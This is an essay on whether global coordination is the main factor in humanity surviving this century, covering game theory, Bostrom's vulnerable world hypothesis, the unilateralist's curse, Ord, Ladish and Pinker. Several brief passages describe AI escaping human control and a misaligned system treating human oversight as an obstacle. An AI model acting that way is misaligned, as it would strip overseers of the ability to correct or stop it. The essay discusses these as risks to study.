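# Is coordination humanity's greatest challenge in surviving this century? The arguments for and against

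## What the claim says, and three things that might decide survival

Existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Philosophers, economists and scientists have studied it as a distinct field since the early 2000s, and many of them think survival through this century depends most on whether states, firms and scientists can act together. Others expect humanity to survive without new global arrangements, or think scientific knowledge or the competence of governments and companies matters more. Part of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "survival", "coordination" and "greatest challenge".

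Extinction risk is the chance that no humans survive. Existential risk also includes the chance of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, though people would go on living in both cases. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, at least 10% in most forecasting surveys. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then alive, which would roughly meet that threshold, but the 1918 influenza killed perhaps 3 to 6% and would not. Humanity recovered from both, so neither was existential.

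Most of the literature is about five dangers. A nuclear war would kill by blast, fire and radiation, and soot from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests far from the fighting. An engineered pandemic would start when someone released, on purpose or by accident, a pathogen altered to spread or kill more than natural ones do. Artificial intelligence might escape human control and pursue aims its developers never intended, or it might give a small group of people overwhelming power. Extreme climate change could make whole regions unliveable, and strain food supplies and raise the risk of conflict elsewhere. Natural events, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, are the only danger of the five that human choices don't cause.

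### Necessary, bottleneck or greatest challenge

In this debate, coordination means that separate actors choose compatible actions that none of them could safely take alone. They may do this through treaties, norms, markets or authority. One can make at least three claims for it.

The claim could mean that coordination is necessary for humanity to survive. Vision of Earth, a blog on global problems, takes roughly this view, arguing that escaping existential risks will almost certainly require deep cooperation among all countries. The claim could also mean that coordination is the bottleneck, meaning that a little more of it would reduce the risk more than a little more of anything else. The phrase "greatest challenge" adds a third meaning by ranking coordination above every other task of the century, including those, like ending poverty, that have little to do with survival.

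Any of these can be true while another is false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that survival requires states to cooperate, scientists to find the right safeguards and institutions to put them in place, with independent chances of 90%, 50% and 80%. The chance of all three is then 36%. Cooperation is necessary here, but raising its chance by five percentage points raises the total only to 38%, while the same increase for finding safeguards raises it to 39.6%, so knowledge is the bottleneck. Conversely, coordination might be unnecessary because humanity has a fair chance of surviving without new agreements, and the next agreement might still remove more danger than the next discovery.

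If the total existential risk this century were tiny, coordination could be the best way to reduce it and still be a less important challenge than malaria, at least to people who do not give enormous weight to future generations.

More effort spent on coordination does not always produce more coordination, since ten years of diplomacy may end without an agreement. Someone can therefore accept that coordination is the bottleneck and still put their money into laboratories.

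The coordination view holds that survival this century depends more on coordination than on anything else. This view is closest to the bottleneck claim. Showing that coordination is necessary does not prove the view, because knowledge might be just as necessary.

### Wanting, knowing and doing

Besides coordination, the two main factors that might decide survival are technical progress and institutional capacity. Technical progress means new knowledge or tools, which may create a danger or protect against one. Institutional capacity is the ability of a government, firm or international body to notice a danger, decide what to do, and do it. To tell the three factors apart, we can ask whether a danger would remain if only one thing changed: if everyone wanted the same thing, if everyone knew what to do, or if everyone could carry it out.

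An asteroid on course for Earth would be dangerous even if everyone had the same aims, since nobody wants the impact. The outcome would depend on knowledge and means. By contrast, governments already know how not to launch nuclear weapons, and if they all wanted the same thing, most of the danger of nuclear war would disappear. The remaining danger would come from accidents and false alarms, which are largely a matter of capacity.

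Drug resistance is a less obvious case. Microbes that survive a drug pass on their advantage, and resistant strains cross borders. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies why countries do and do not cooperate, wrote in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that existing methods could stop resistance, but very little was being done with them. More knowledge would always help, but he did not think it was the main thing lacking. From outside, a lack of capacity can look like a lack of will. The same volume's preface, summarising a paper by Heather Baser, notes that most developing countries could neither take part properly in negotiations over such problems nor implement the results. Some efforts, such as smallpox eradication, have required shared purpose, research and money for poor countries all at once.

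The questions separate the factors less clearly when one factor can substitute for another. AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is an example. If everyone wanted safe systems but nobody knew how to build them, the danger would remain for as long as developers kept building, but an agreement to wait could substitute for the missing knowledge. Conversely, a safeguard so cheap and useful that every developer adopted it out of self-interest would reduce the need for a treaty.

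"If everyone wanted the same thing" also hides a difficulty. People may want the same outcome and miss it because each doubts the others.

### Two games

Economists call a situation a collective action problem when each actor's own incentives lead to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. There is no limit to how bad that result can be. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that they all have an interest in avoiding.

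The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. Here two states, A and B, can each hold back from a dangerous technology or race for it. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

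| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Trust doesn't change this. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Racing is better by one point at every value of *p*, even for a state that is certain its rival will hold back.

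A penalty would change A's mind. A fine of 2 points on anyone who races would leave a lone racer with 3, less than the 4 from holding back, and each of two racers with −1, less than the 0 from holding back alone. Any fine above 1 would work. A state can impose such a fine within its borders, but no authority can do so between countries, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. Barrett explained in the Task Force chapter why that is hard. The punishment must be severe enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. It must also be credible, meaning that the punishers are better off imposing it than doing nothing. But harsher punishments tend to hurt the punishers more, which makes them less credible. Two neighbours can solve this problem. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one of them stops, the other has good reason to stop as well, and both know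 it. Among many countries, stopping in protest may only hurt those who stop.

Repetition can help, because players who meet again can reward or punish earlier moves. It helps less with existential risk than with trade or fishing, because there might be no next round in which to punish a cheat.

If the payoff for racing alone drops from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, winning the race is worth less than calling it off. This could be the case if the technology endangers whoever builds it.

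| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs in *The Stag Hunt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately. A's best reply is now to do the same as B, whether B holds back or races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth *p* + 1, so A should hold back, even without the threat of a fine, if A thinks *p* is above one third.

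"Only trust" can still be a lot to ask. If holding back while the other side races means ruin, say −10 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from a third to 11/13, or about 85%. Verification lets parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Inspectors can help in the assurance game simply by raising *p*, but in the prisoner's dilemma their reports matter only if a penalty follows.

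Barrett tells the games apart by asking whether acting pays for the last country once all the others have acted. The answer matters a lot in practice because, in his view, the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination (Barrett 2016, slides on climate policy). He means coordination in the economists' narrow sense, which covers games like the second; on the wider definition used in this debate, both games are coordination problems. Real negotiations may involve both games at once. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett traced the difficulty of limiting emissions both to the temptation to free ride and to countries' unwillingness to cut without assurance that others will.

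The game can also change. Suppose that warming beyond a known threshold brings catastrophe, and that China and the United States must both cut emissions to avoid crossing it. Each then has a selfish reason to cut if it is confident that enough others will, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) makes this argument, but also reports Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's finding that the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma when nobody is sure where the threshold lies. So research that locates the threshold can make agreement easier even if nobody becomes more cooperative. A change in attitudes can also make agreement easier. *Earth stewardship* (2022) argues that the temptation to cheat would shrink if each nation came to prefer doing its part as long as most others committed to doing theirs.

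### Four kinds of global public good

Protection from a worldwide danger is a global public good. It reaches every country, whether or not that country helped pay for it, and one country's safety takes nothing away from another's. Countries are therefore tempted to free ride by letting others pay. How much damage this does depends on how their separate efforts combine, and Barrett's classification is useful here.

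If three countries make efforts of 1, 5 and 9, the amount of a good they supply depends on how those efforts combine. For some goods, the supply is the sum, here 15. Cutting greenhouse gases is the standard example, since a tonne avoided has the same benefit anywhere. For a weakest-link good, the supply equals the smallest effort, here 1. Barrett put defence against bioterrorism in this class, because a pathogen released in any one country would threaten all the others. For a single-best-effort good, the supply equals the largest effort, here 9. The polio vaccine is an example, because once somebody had worked out how to make it, the whole world could use the knowledge. If the country making the smallest effort doubles it from 1 to 2, the sum rises by a fifteenth, the weakest-link supply doubles, and the single-best-effort supply stays the same.

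This arithmetic does not apply to mutual restraint. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers restraint in a separate chapter, on things states should agree not to do, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Restraint may require no money or skill, but each state may prefer that all the others refrain while it does not. Where that is so, states face a prisoner's dilemma, and enforcement is the hard part.

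Single best efforts look like the easy case, and Barrett explained when they are. If the country that gains most would gain more than the whole cost, it will probably pay alone. He judged that the United States was in that position with polio vaccines. If only the combined gains of several countries exceed the cost, they have to pool their money, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN. Even a country that would profit from acting alone may hold back in the hope that another rich country pays, as Anomaly (2009) noted in a review of *Why Cooperate?*. His main complaint was that Barrett had stretched the idea to things like a ban on therapeutic cloning, which not everybody regards as a benefit. That objection hardly applies to survival itself, but it can apply to particular measures taken to secure it.

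The dangers can be sorted by how much cooperation each requires. Climate change requires large efforts from many countries, while deflecting an asteroid may require only one capable country. People disagree about where artificial intelligence belongs. Safety is a weakest-link good if one careless project could ruin everyone. But if the first careful project could protect everyone, safety depends on a single best effort, and the case for putting agreement first is much weaker.

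### Hope is a separate question

How likely humanity is to survive and what its survival depends on are different questions, and people combine the answers in different ways. Someone may think AI alignment is hopeless in the time available and therefore demand a treaty to stop firms from building the most powerful systems. Here pessimism about technical progress leads to the coordination view, because even a slim chance of agreement is better than research that would achieve almost nothing. Someone else may agree that survival depends on agreement and be optimistic, since states have avoided nuclear war so far. An engineer may expect no worthwhile treaty and still be optimistic, trusting that defences will improve faster than weapons. A health official may believe that the knowledge exists and the treaties are signed, but have little hope that the ministries responsible will act on them.

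Readers can therefore easily confuse evidence about whether humanity will survive with evidence about whether coordination is its greatest challenge. A long run of failed treaties would make survival look less likely to anyone who holds the coordination view, but it would not alone give them a reason to drop that view.

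## The case that global coordination decides survival

The most developed argument for the coordination view starts from technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to put a ball back.

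Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everybody condemns, and no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

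Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold because he wanted to know when drastic remedies would be justified, and a catastrophe well short of extinction would justify them. Humanity could therefore survive every black ball even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

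### Four ways to be vulnerable

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In this scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom finds it plausible that no threat could deter more than one person in a million from causing mass destruction. In a world of eight billion that is over 8,000 people, and a few hundred of them, each acting alone, could ruin civilisation. A weapon that does more damage per use could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same five could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions,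 one successful group would be enough to ruin civilisation.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped guarantee that each superpower could hit back after an attack. In Bostrom's hypothetical "safe first strike", submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first would come through fairly well, while the other would lose everything. Two governments that wanted peace might therefore attack out of fear. This resembles the version of the assurance game in which a side that holds back alone is ruined.

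Type-2b has no such powerful actor. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and the world heats by 15 or 20°C. Each driver and factory owner gains a little by emitting and adds almost nothing to the total.

Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresaw, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. The calculated chance of that is negligible, but the calculation could contain a hidden mistake. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which the people responsible would have gone ahead even if perfectly coordinated. Better knowledge might prevent such an accident, but an agreement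 would not, because everyone involved would believe the experiment was safe.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and resolving it would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, might have tested it anyway for fear of a German bomb. They would have lacked knowledge, but because of the rivalry they would not have had time to get it.

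### Why Bostrom rejects the other remedies

Stopping technological progress would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He instead favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper route to bomb material would do more harm than slightly cheaper nuclear power would do good. But this approach gives no lasting safety where protective technologies are much harder to develop than destructive ones, or where attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

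Changing what people want is no more promising. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because a new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everybody, and in the worst cases a single attacker is enough. For Type-2b, he imagines an action that saves each person a share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. A saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, this would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2%.

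Secrecy fails when others rediscover the secret, controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom concludes by elimination that a general remedy needs two capacities. The first is extremely effective policing inside states, which would mean near-total surveillance for the weapons that are easiest to make. The second is global governance strong enough to make states join and keep agreements even when they have strong incentives to refuse. Policing citizens would not prevent a first strike by a state. And where one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declined to police its citizens would leave all the others exposed, which makes protection a weakest-link good.

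The word "general" limits Bostrom's claim. He recommends starting with narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of staff, and claims only that they would leave some vulnerabilities uncovered. If the urn holds just a few black balls and each has its own remedy, humanity might never need a general one. In theory, one superpower could also provide the global governance he describes without any agreement, if it were dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else. That would still be coordination, but by authority, which is probably not what most advocates of cooperation have in mind.

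Bostrom does not think states can safely wait until a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is in sight. Negotiations may last decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. But if a blogger works out how to misuse a newly published result in biology, governments might have only hours or days to respond.

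### The unilateralist's curse

Most of Bostrom's scenarios involve malice, fear or self-interest. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that coordination can fail even among people who all want what is best for everyone. If any one of many actors can take a step alone, and each will take it if they judge it beneficial, then whoever most underrates the harm of a harmful step decides for everybody. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, released some, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

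The calculation is short. If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of 100 actors has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs, *P*, is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With ten actors it is just under 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If all 100 actors take enough extra care to halve their chance of error, *P* falls only to 39%. Lowering it to 10% would require cutting each actor's chance to about 0.1%.

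In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of five actors does is about 58%. An actor who understands this should set a threshold above zero. With some further assumptions about how good such steps usually are, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

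For a given *p*, correlated errors make it much less likely that anybody goes ahead. With a *p* of 1%, the chance is just 1% if all 100 actors rely on the same report, and so err together or not at all. It is just under 10% if they form ten groups of ten and each group shares one judgement. But correlated errors also weaken the safeguards. A majority vote would almost certainly stop the step if the errors were independent, whereas if everyone errs together, the majority is wrong as often as any one member. Whatever causes the correlation, such as enthusiasm across a whole industry, may also raise *p* itself. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledged that real actors are unlikely to have independent information. For a *p* of 1%, 63% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

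The same working paper noted an exception that matters for extinction. *P* approaches 1 as the number of actors grows, unless there is a limit to how far they can misjudge the step's value and the step's harm exceeds that limit. Nobody who wants the common good will release a doomsday pathogen by misjudging its benefits, however many people could do it, but someone might well misjudge the benefits of publishing research that would help another person make one.

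Actors can avoid the unilateralist's curse by pooling what they know, voting, or deferring to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the Asilomar conference the next year produced guidelines. National laws may only shift the problem from individuals to countries, since the most permissive country then decides. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because a single state can block a treaty by mistake. If a treaty needs ratification by all 100 states, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 63% of the time.

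*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that lone dissenters have done the world a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that history does not clearly favour their advice. They mentioned Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access presumably would not have. They suggested that people may remember the successes better, and that the curse may have offset too much conformity when people were more deferential. Both suggestions are plausible, but they offered little evidence for either. The record is a good reason not to apply their principle to science as a whole, but it is a weaker guide to steps that could kill everyone, because later successes cannot make up for extinction.

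### A public good twice over

Even if nobody takes a reckless step, too few may pay for safety. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that the world undersupplies protection from existential risk because this protection is a public good across countries and generations. Countries can free ride on each other's efforts, and most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot vote, bargain or contribute.

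An example with invented numbers shows how the two shortfalls differ. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to people alive today, spread evenly among them. A country with 4% of the world's population would gain only $4 billion, less than the safeguard costs, so it will not pay for it alone. A treaty to share the bill would solve that. Suppose another safeguard costs $200 billion and is worth $100 billion to people alive today, but $1,000 billion to everyone who will ever live. Governments that cooperated perfectly would still turn it down if they counted only the living. Future people cannot sign a treaty, so this second shortfall depends on how much today's citizens and institutions care about them.

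Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, developed Ord's point in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In his model, the chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. Firms and states build capability for profit or strategic advantage. They have less reason to build defences, since much of the benefit goes to rivals and later generations. Leigh also cited work by Jones (2025) in which spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce existential risk from AI can be justified even without counting the benefits to future people. If that is right, a large country might gain by paying for a good deal of protection alone, and free riding cannot fully explain why governments spend so little.

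Ord's favourite illustration of the neglect is that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream, a comparison he made at a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*. Low spending is a failure only if the danger is large, and Ord thinks it is, putting it at one in six over the coming century. Poor coordination is only one of the causes he gives. In a passage from his book, reproduced in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he wrote that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could never recover from.

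### Would technology really cause extinction?

Jeffrey Ladish, who writes about existential risk, made a bolder claim in the title of a 2020 essay, *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*. He began with how rivalry leads to dangerous inventions. Physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared Nazi Germany would build it first, and fear of an American programme was enough to make the Soviet Union produce anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Even without an enemy, people invent things for profit and prestige, while preventing an invention brings no fame. Ladish argued that if research continues, somebody will eventually invent a technology that causes human extinction, which he calls a black marble, and that persuading 90% of inventors to hold back will not be enough to prevent this. He thought coordination was necessary but might not be enough, since even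 fully cooperating countries might invent such a technology by accident.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that "will" was far too strong. Ladish replied that the argument assumed only continued progress in fields such as computing and biotechnology. Hanson said it assumed much more, and Ladish agreed that he was also assuming progress would lead people to some self-sustaining process that kills everyone, such as runaway AI or a synthetic organism. Hanson answered that past technology shows no such pattern. Ladish accepted this but thought evolution was a better comparison, because new forms of life have sometimes displaced old ones. Hanson replied that species tend to improve without any one improvement destroying them. When Ladish pointed out that specialised species often die out, Hanson said that fragility from specialisation was a different matter.

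Hanson was right about "will". Even Bostrom found no civilisation clearly destroyed by its own inventions, except perhaps in local cases such as Easter Island. That record is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to record a failure, and it may be a poor guide to entirely new kinds of technology. But it does not support near-certainty. Ladish also conceded that he could imagine the next 100 to 500 years passing without a black marble, and would be surprised only if none turned up over thousands of years. His argument could therefore be sound but have little bearing on this century.

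A commenter on the essay objected to the urn metaphor, arguing that research is directed rather than a random draw, so people should see many dangers coming. Anyone trying to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, for example, would raise alarms through the materials they bought or the energy they used. Ladish replied that the urn is a simplification, but that it captures how hard it is to predict what a technology will do before someone invents it. Bostrom had anticipated the problem and revised the metaphor so that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, some might be tied together so that pulling one out brings others with it, and many people might be reaching in at once.

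These revisions partly support the objection. If there are early signs of which technologies are dangerous, governments and funders can avoid some of them without transforming the world order. But when many people could develop a technology, it's not enough for one careful person to notice a warning sign, because everyone else has to hold back too. The point about alarms is strong for bombs, which need rare materials, but weaker for dangerous information.

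The same commenter suggested that international agreements can make war more likely, citing the commitments that preceded the First World War. Ladish offered the Peace of Westphalia as an example of great powers arranging a lasting peace, but admitted that the coordination he wanted had no precedent and might be impossible.

### Why agreement might fail

Many who think survival depends on coordination also expect it to fail, though neither belief implies the other. One reason for their pessimism is the number of states that must cooperate. In the assurance game where holding back alone means ruin, a state needed about 85% confidence that its one rival would hold back. Suppose there are ten states, and a single racer ruins everyone who holds back. Each state now needs 85% confidence that all nine others will hold back. Even if it is 98% confident in each of them, and their choices are independent,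 its confidence in all nine is 0.98^9, or about 83%. That is below the threshold, so it should race.

Political attention is short. Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that humanity mostly learns by trial and error, which works only while the last error is still felt, perhaps for a couple of election cycles and sometimes for generations. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so politicians would have to learn from smaller disasters. In Leigh's discouraging example, many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, despite warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. Those were failures within single countries, though, and support the case for institutional capacity at least as well as the case for coordination.

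Whoever develops a risky technology first may keep the reward while everyone shares the risk. Bostrom suggested that a leading AI developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead to someone less careful. So even a government that would prefer everyone to stop may keep going.

Verification is hard when the dangerous thing leaves few traces. A commenter on Ladish's essay observed that AI is entirely information, which is easy to copy and hide, and that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous region begins. Secrecy makes agreement harder too. In Bostrom's version of history, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Governments would have the same difficulty explaining to each other what they must all ban.

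Trust is the other weak point. Bostrom thinks the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. Hostile powers have less goodwill, and they can lose it after an agreement is in force. In the comments on his essay, Ladish remarked that nuclear arms control treaties had been fairly successful but were now failing.

### What the conclusion depends on

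Coordination is necessary for survival this century only if researchers discover a black ball within decades and it would cause extinction or permanent ruin, which is far worse than the devastation in Bostrom's definition. Protective technology must also come too late or remain too weak, and the people or states able to cause the disaster must be unlikely to hold back voluntarily. Finally, some arrangement must be able to restrain them in time.

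Bostrom and his colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that restraint will come by itself. The claims about timing and the weakness of defence have less support, because Ladish himself was unsure about the timing and Bostrom stipulates in his examples that nothing protects the victims. A reader who expects defences to keep up can accept Bostrom's account of incentives and still reject the conclusion that survival depends on global coordination.

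Even if all these premises hold, they show only that coordination is necessary, not that it is the bottleneck. Ladish called international coordination humanity's best chance of avoiding extinction, but he did not compare it with the alternatives.

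## The case for expecting humanity to survive

Ladish expected technology to destroy humanity unless countries learned to cooperate, but the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it is humanity's best hope of survival, at least for a while. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and an essay adapted from it, he argued that some of the dangers people worry about are imaginary and that people can solve the real ones. He does not rule out a cataclysm, but he objects to treating every danger as a coming apocalypse because he thinks this leads to bad estimates and decisions.

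### The record of doomsday

Prophets have announced the end of the world since biblical times, and Pinker thinks scientists are prone to the same error. His main example is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900, so experts warned that banks, aircraft and power stations might fail. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Little went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had not prepared, and Pinker concluded that there had been almost no danger.

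The US Senate's final report on the Y2K bug concluded instead that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30%. A false alarm and a successful precaution both end with nothing happening, so the best evidence comes from systems that nobody fixed. Pinker was right to look at those, but a small business's success without repairs is weak evidence that a large bank's mainframe would have kept working without them. And preachers' failed predictions are no evidence against climate scientists, who have different reasons for their warnings.

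Pinker compares the fear of AI to the fear of Y2K. He argues that a designed intelligence need not share the human appetite for dominance, and that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful system would hardly give it control of the world without testing it. But an AI could be dangerous without that appetite. ÓhÉigeartaigh explained in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could kill everyone, that a system whose goals differ from ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, but a developer afraid of losing its lead may not take the time to test.

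Pinker also distrusts the probabilities. Nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a figure like 1 in 1,000 mostly reflects how confident somebody feels. He thinks such figures tend to be too high, because vivid disasters come easily to mind and people who predict doom sound more serious. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that the estimates involve guesswork. But a guess can also be too low, and people easily underrate a disaster that has never happened.

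Alarm can also do harm. Pinker blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on a "missile gap" that did not exist, and notes that American leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein might be developing nuclear weapons. In the assurance game, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too. This is a reason both to be careful with warnings and to want good verification.

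Pinker also worries that a long list of exotic dangers may distract people from climate change and nuclear war, because their money and brainpower are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly argues that, in AI policy, researchers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first. Pinker's other worry is fatalism, and he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love." The survey did not show that one attitude caused the other, and fear moves some people to act. David Denkenberger, who co-wrote research Pinker cites in the book on how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe, does that work because he takes such catastrophes seriously.

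Pinker's best evidence is the list of problems that people have already reduced. The world feeds itself better than it used to, countries have dealt with atmospheric nuclear tests and the ozone hole, and the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output has fallen by 44%. But the climate responds to total emissions, which would return to their original level once output had grown by 79%. Countries dealt with the ozone hole and the tests through international agreements, and Pinker's remedies for nuclear war include stronger international institutions and verified cuts in arsenals. His optimism partly assumes that countries will keep cooperating, so he could be right about humanity's prospects without refuting the view that coordination is its greatest challenge.

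### What a quiet century proves

If the chance of a disaster is 1% every year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a quiet century would be unremarkable. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely, and then lived through a quiet century, should raise their probability for the lower rate from 50% to about 71%. That still leaves about a 29% chance that the higher rate is correct.

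Adam Salisbury, a former admirer of Pinker's statistics, made a related objection in Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe*. He wrote that falling poverty and child mortality are real achievements, but that statistics on them cover only what happened, and accidents often change the course of history. For example, in November 1939 Hitler ended a speech in a Munich beer hall an hour early because fog had forced him to take a train. Thirteen minutes later, a bomb exploded near where he had been standing.

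For most of history, such accidents could do only limited damage. However the Thirty Years' War had gone, it could not have threatened the whole species, because the armies had no weapons capable of it. Since 1945 the possible outcomes have included some far worse than anything on record, which Salisbury calls a "grim left tail", even as the typical outcome has improved. His main example is Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis.

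Salisbury's curves are sketches, since nobody can measure outcomes that did not occur. A near miss may also show that a safeguard worked. But his argument requires only that life can improve while the chance of ruin grows. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a summary of a study by the American research organisation RAND, reports that overall catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the next decade.

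The survival record is much stronger evidence about natural dangers because it is much longer. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, a lineage would have only about a 10% chance of lasting two million years, roughly the age of the genus, so a much higher rate is hard to believe. Over a century, the limit is about 1 in 8,700. It may not apply perfectly today, because early humans did not depend on power grids and long supply chains.

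Pinker claims that technology has made the present era "uniquely safe". He has in mind dangers like asteroids, which astronomers can now track and engineers might be able to deflect. He also says NASA has worked out how to cool a supervolcano by pumping water into it, but that was a thought experiment, and the drilling might trigger an eruption. Even if technology removed every natural danger, it would remove a risk of at most about 1 in 8,700 per century. A single new weapon with a higher chance than that of killing everyone would leave humanity worse off.

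### Why killing everyone is hard

The stronger case for survival rests on how hard it would be to end the species, rather than on humanity's record of surviving so far. A catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the danger and respond to it in time.

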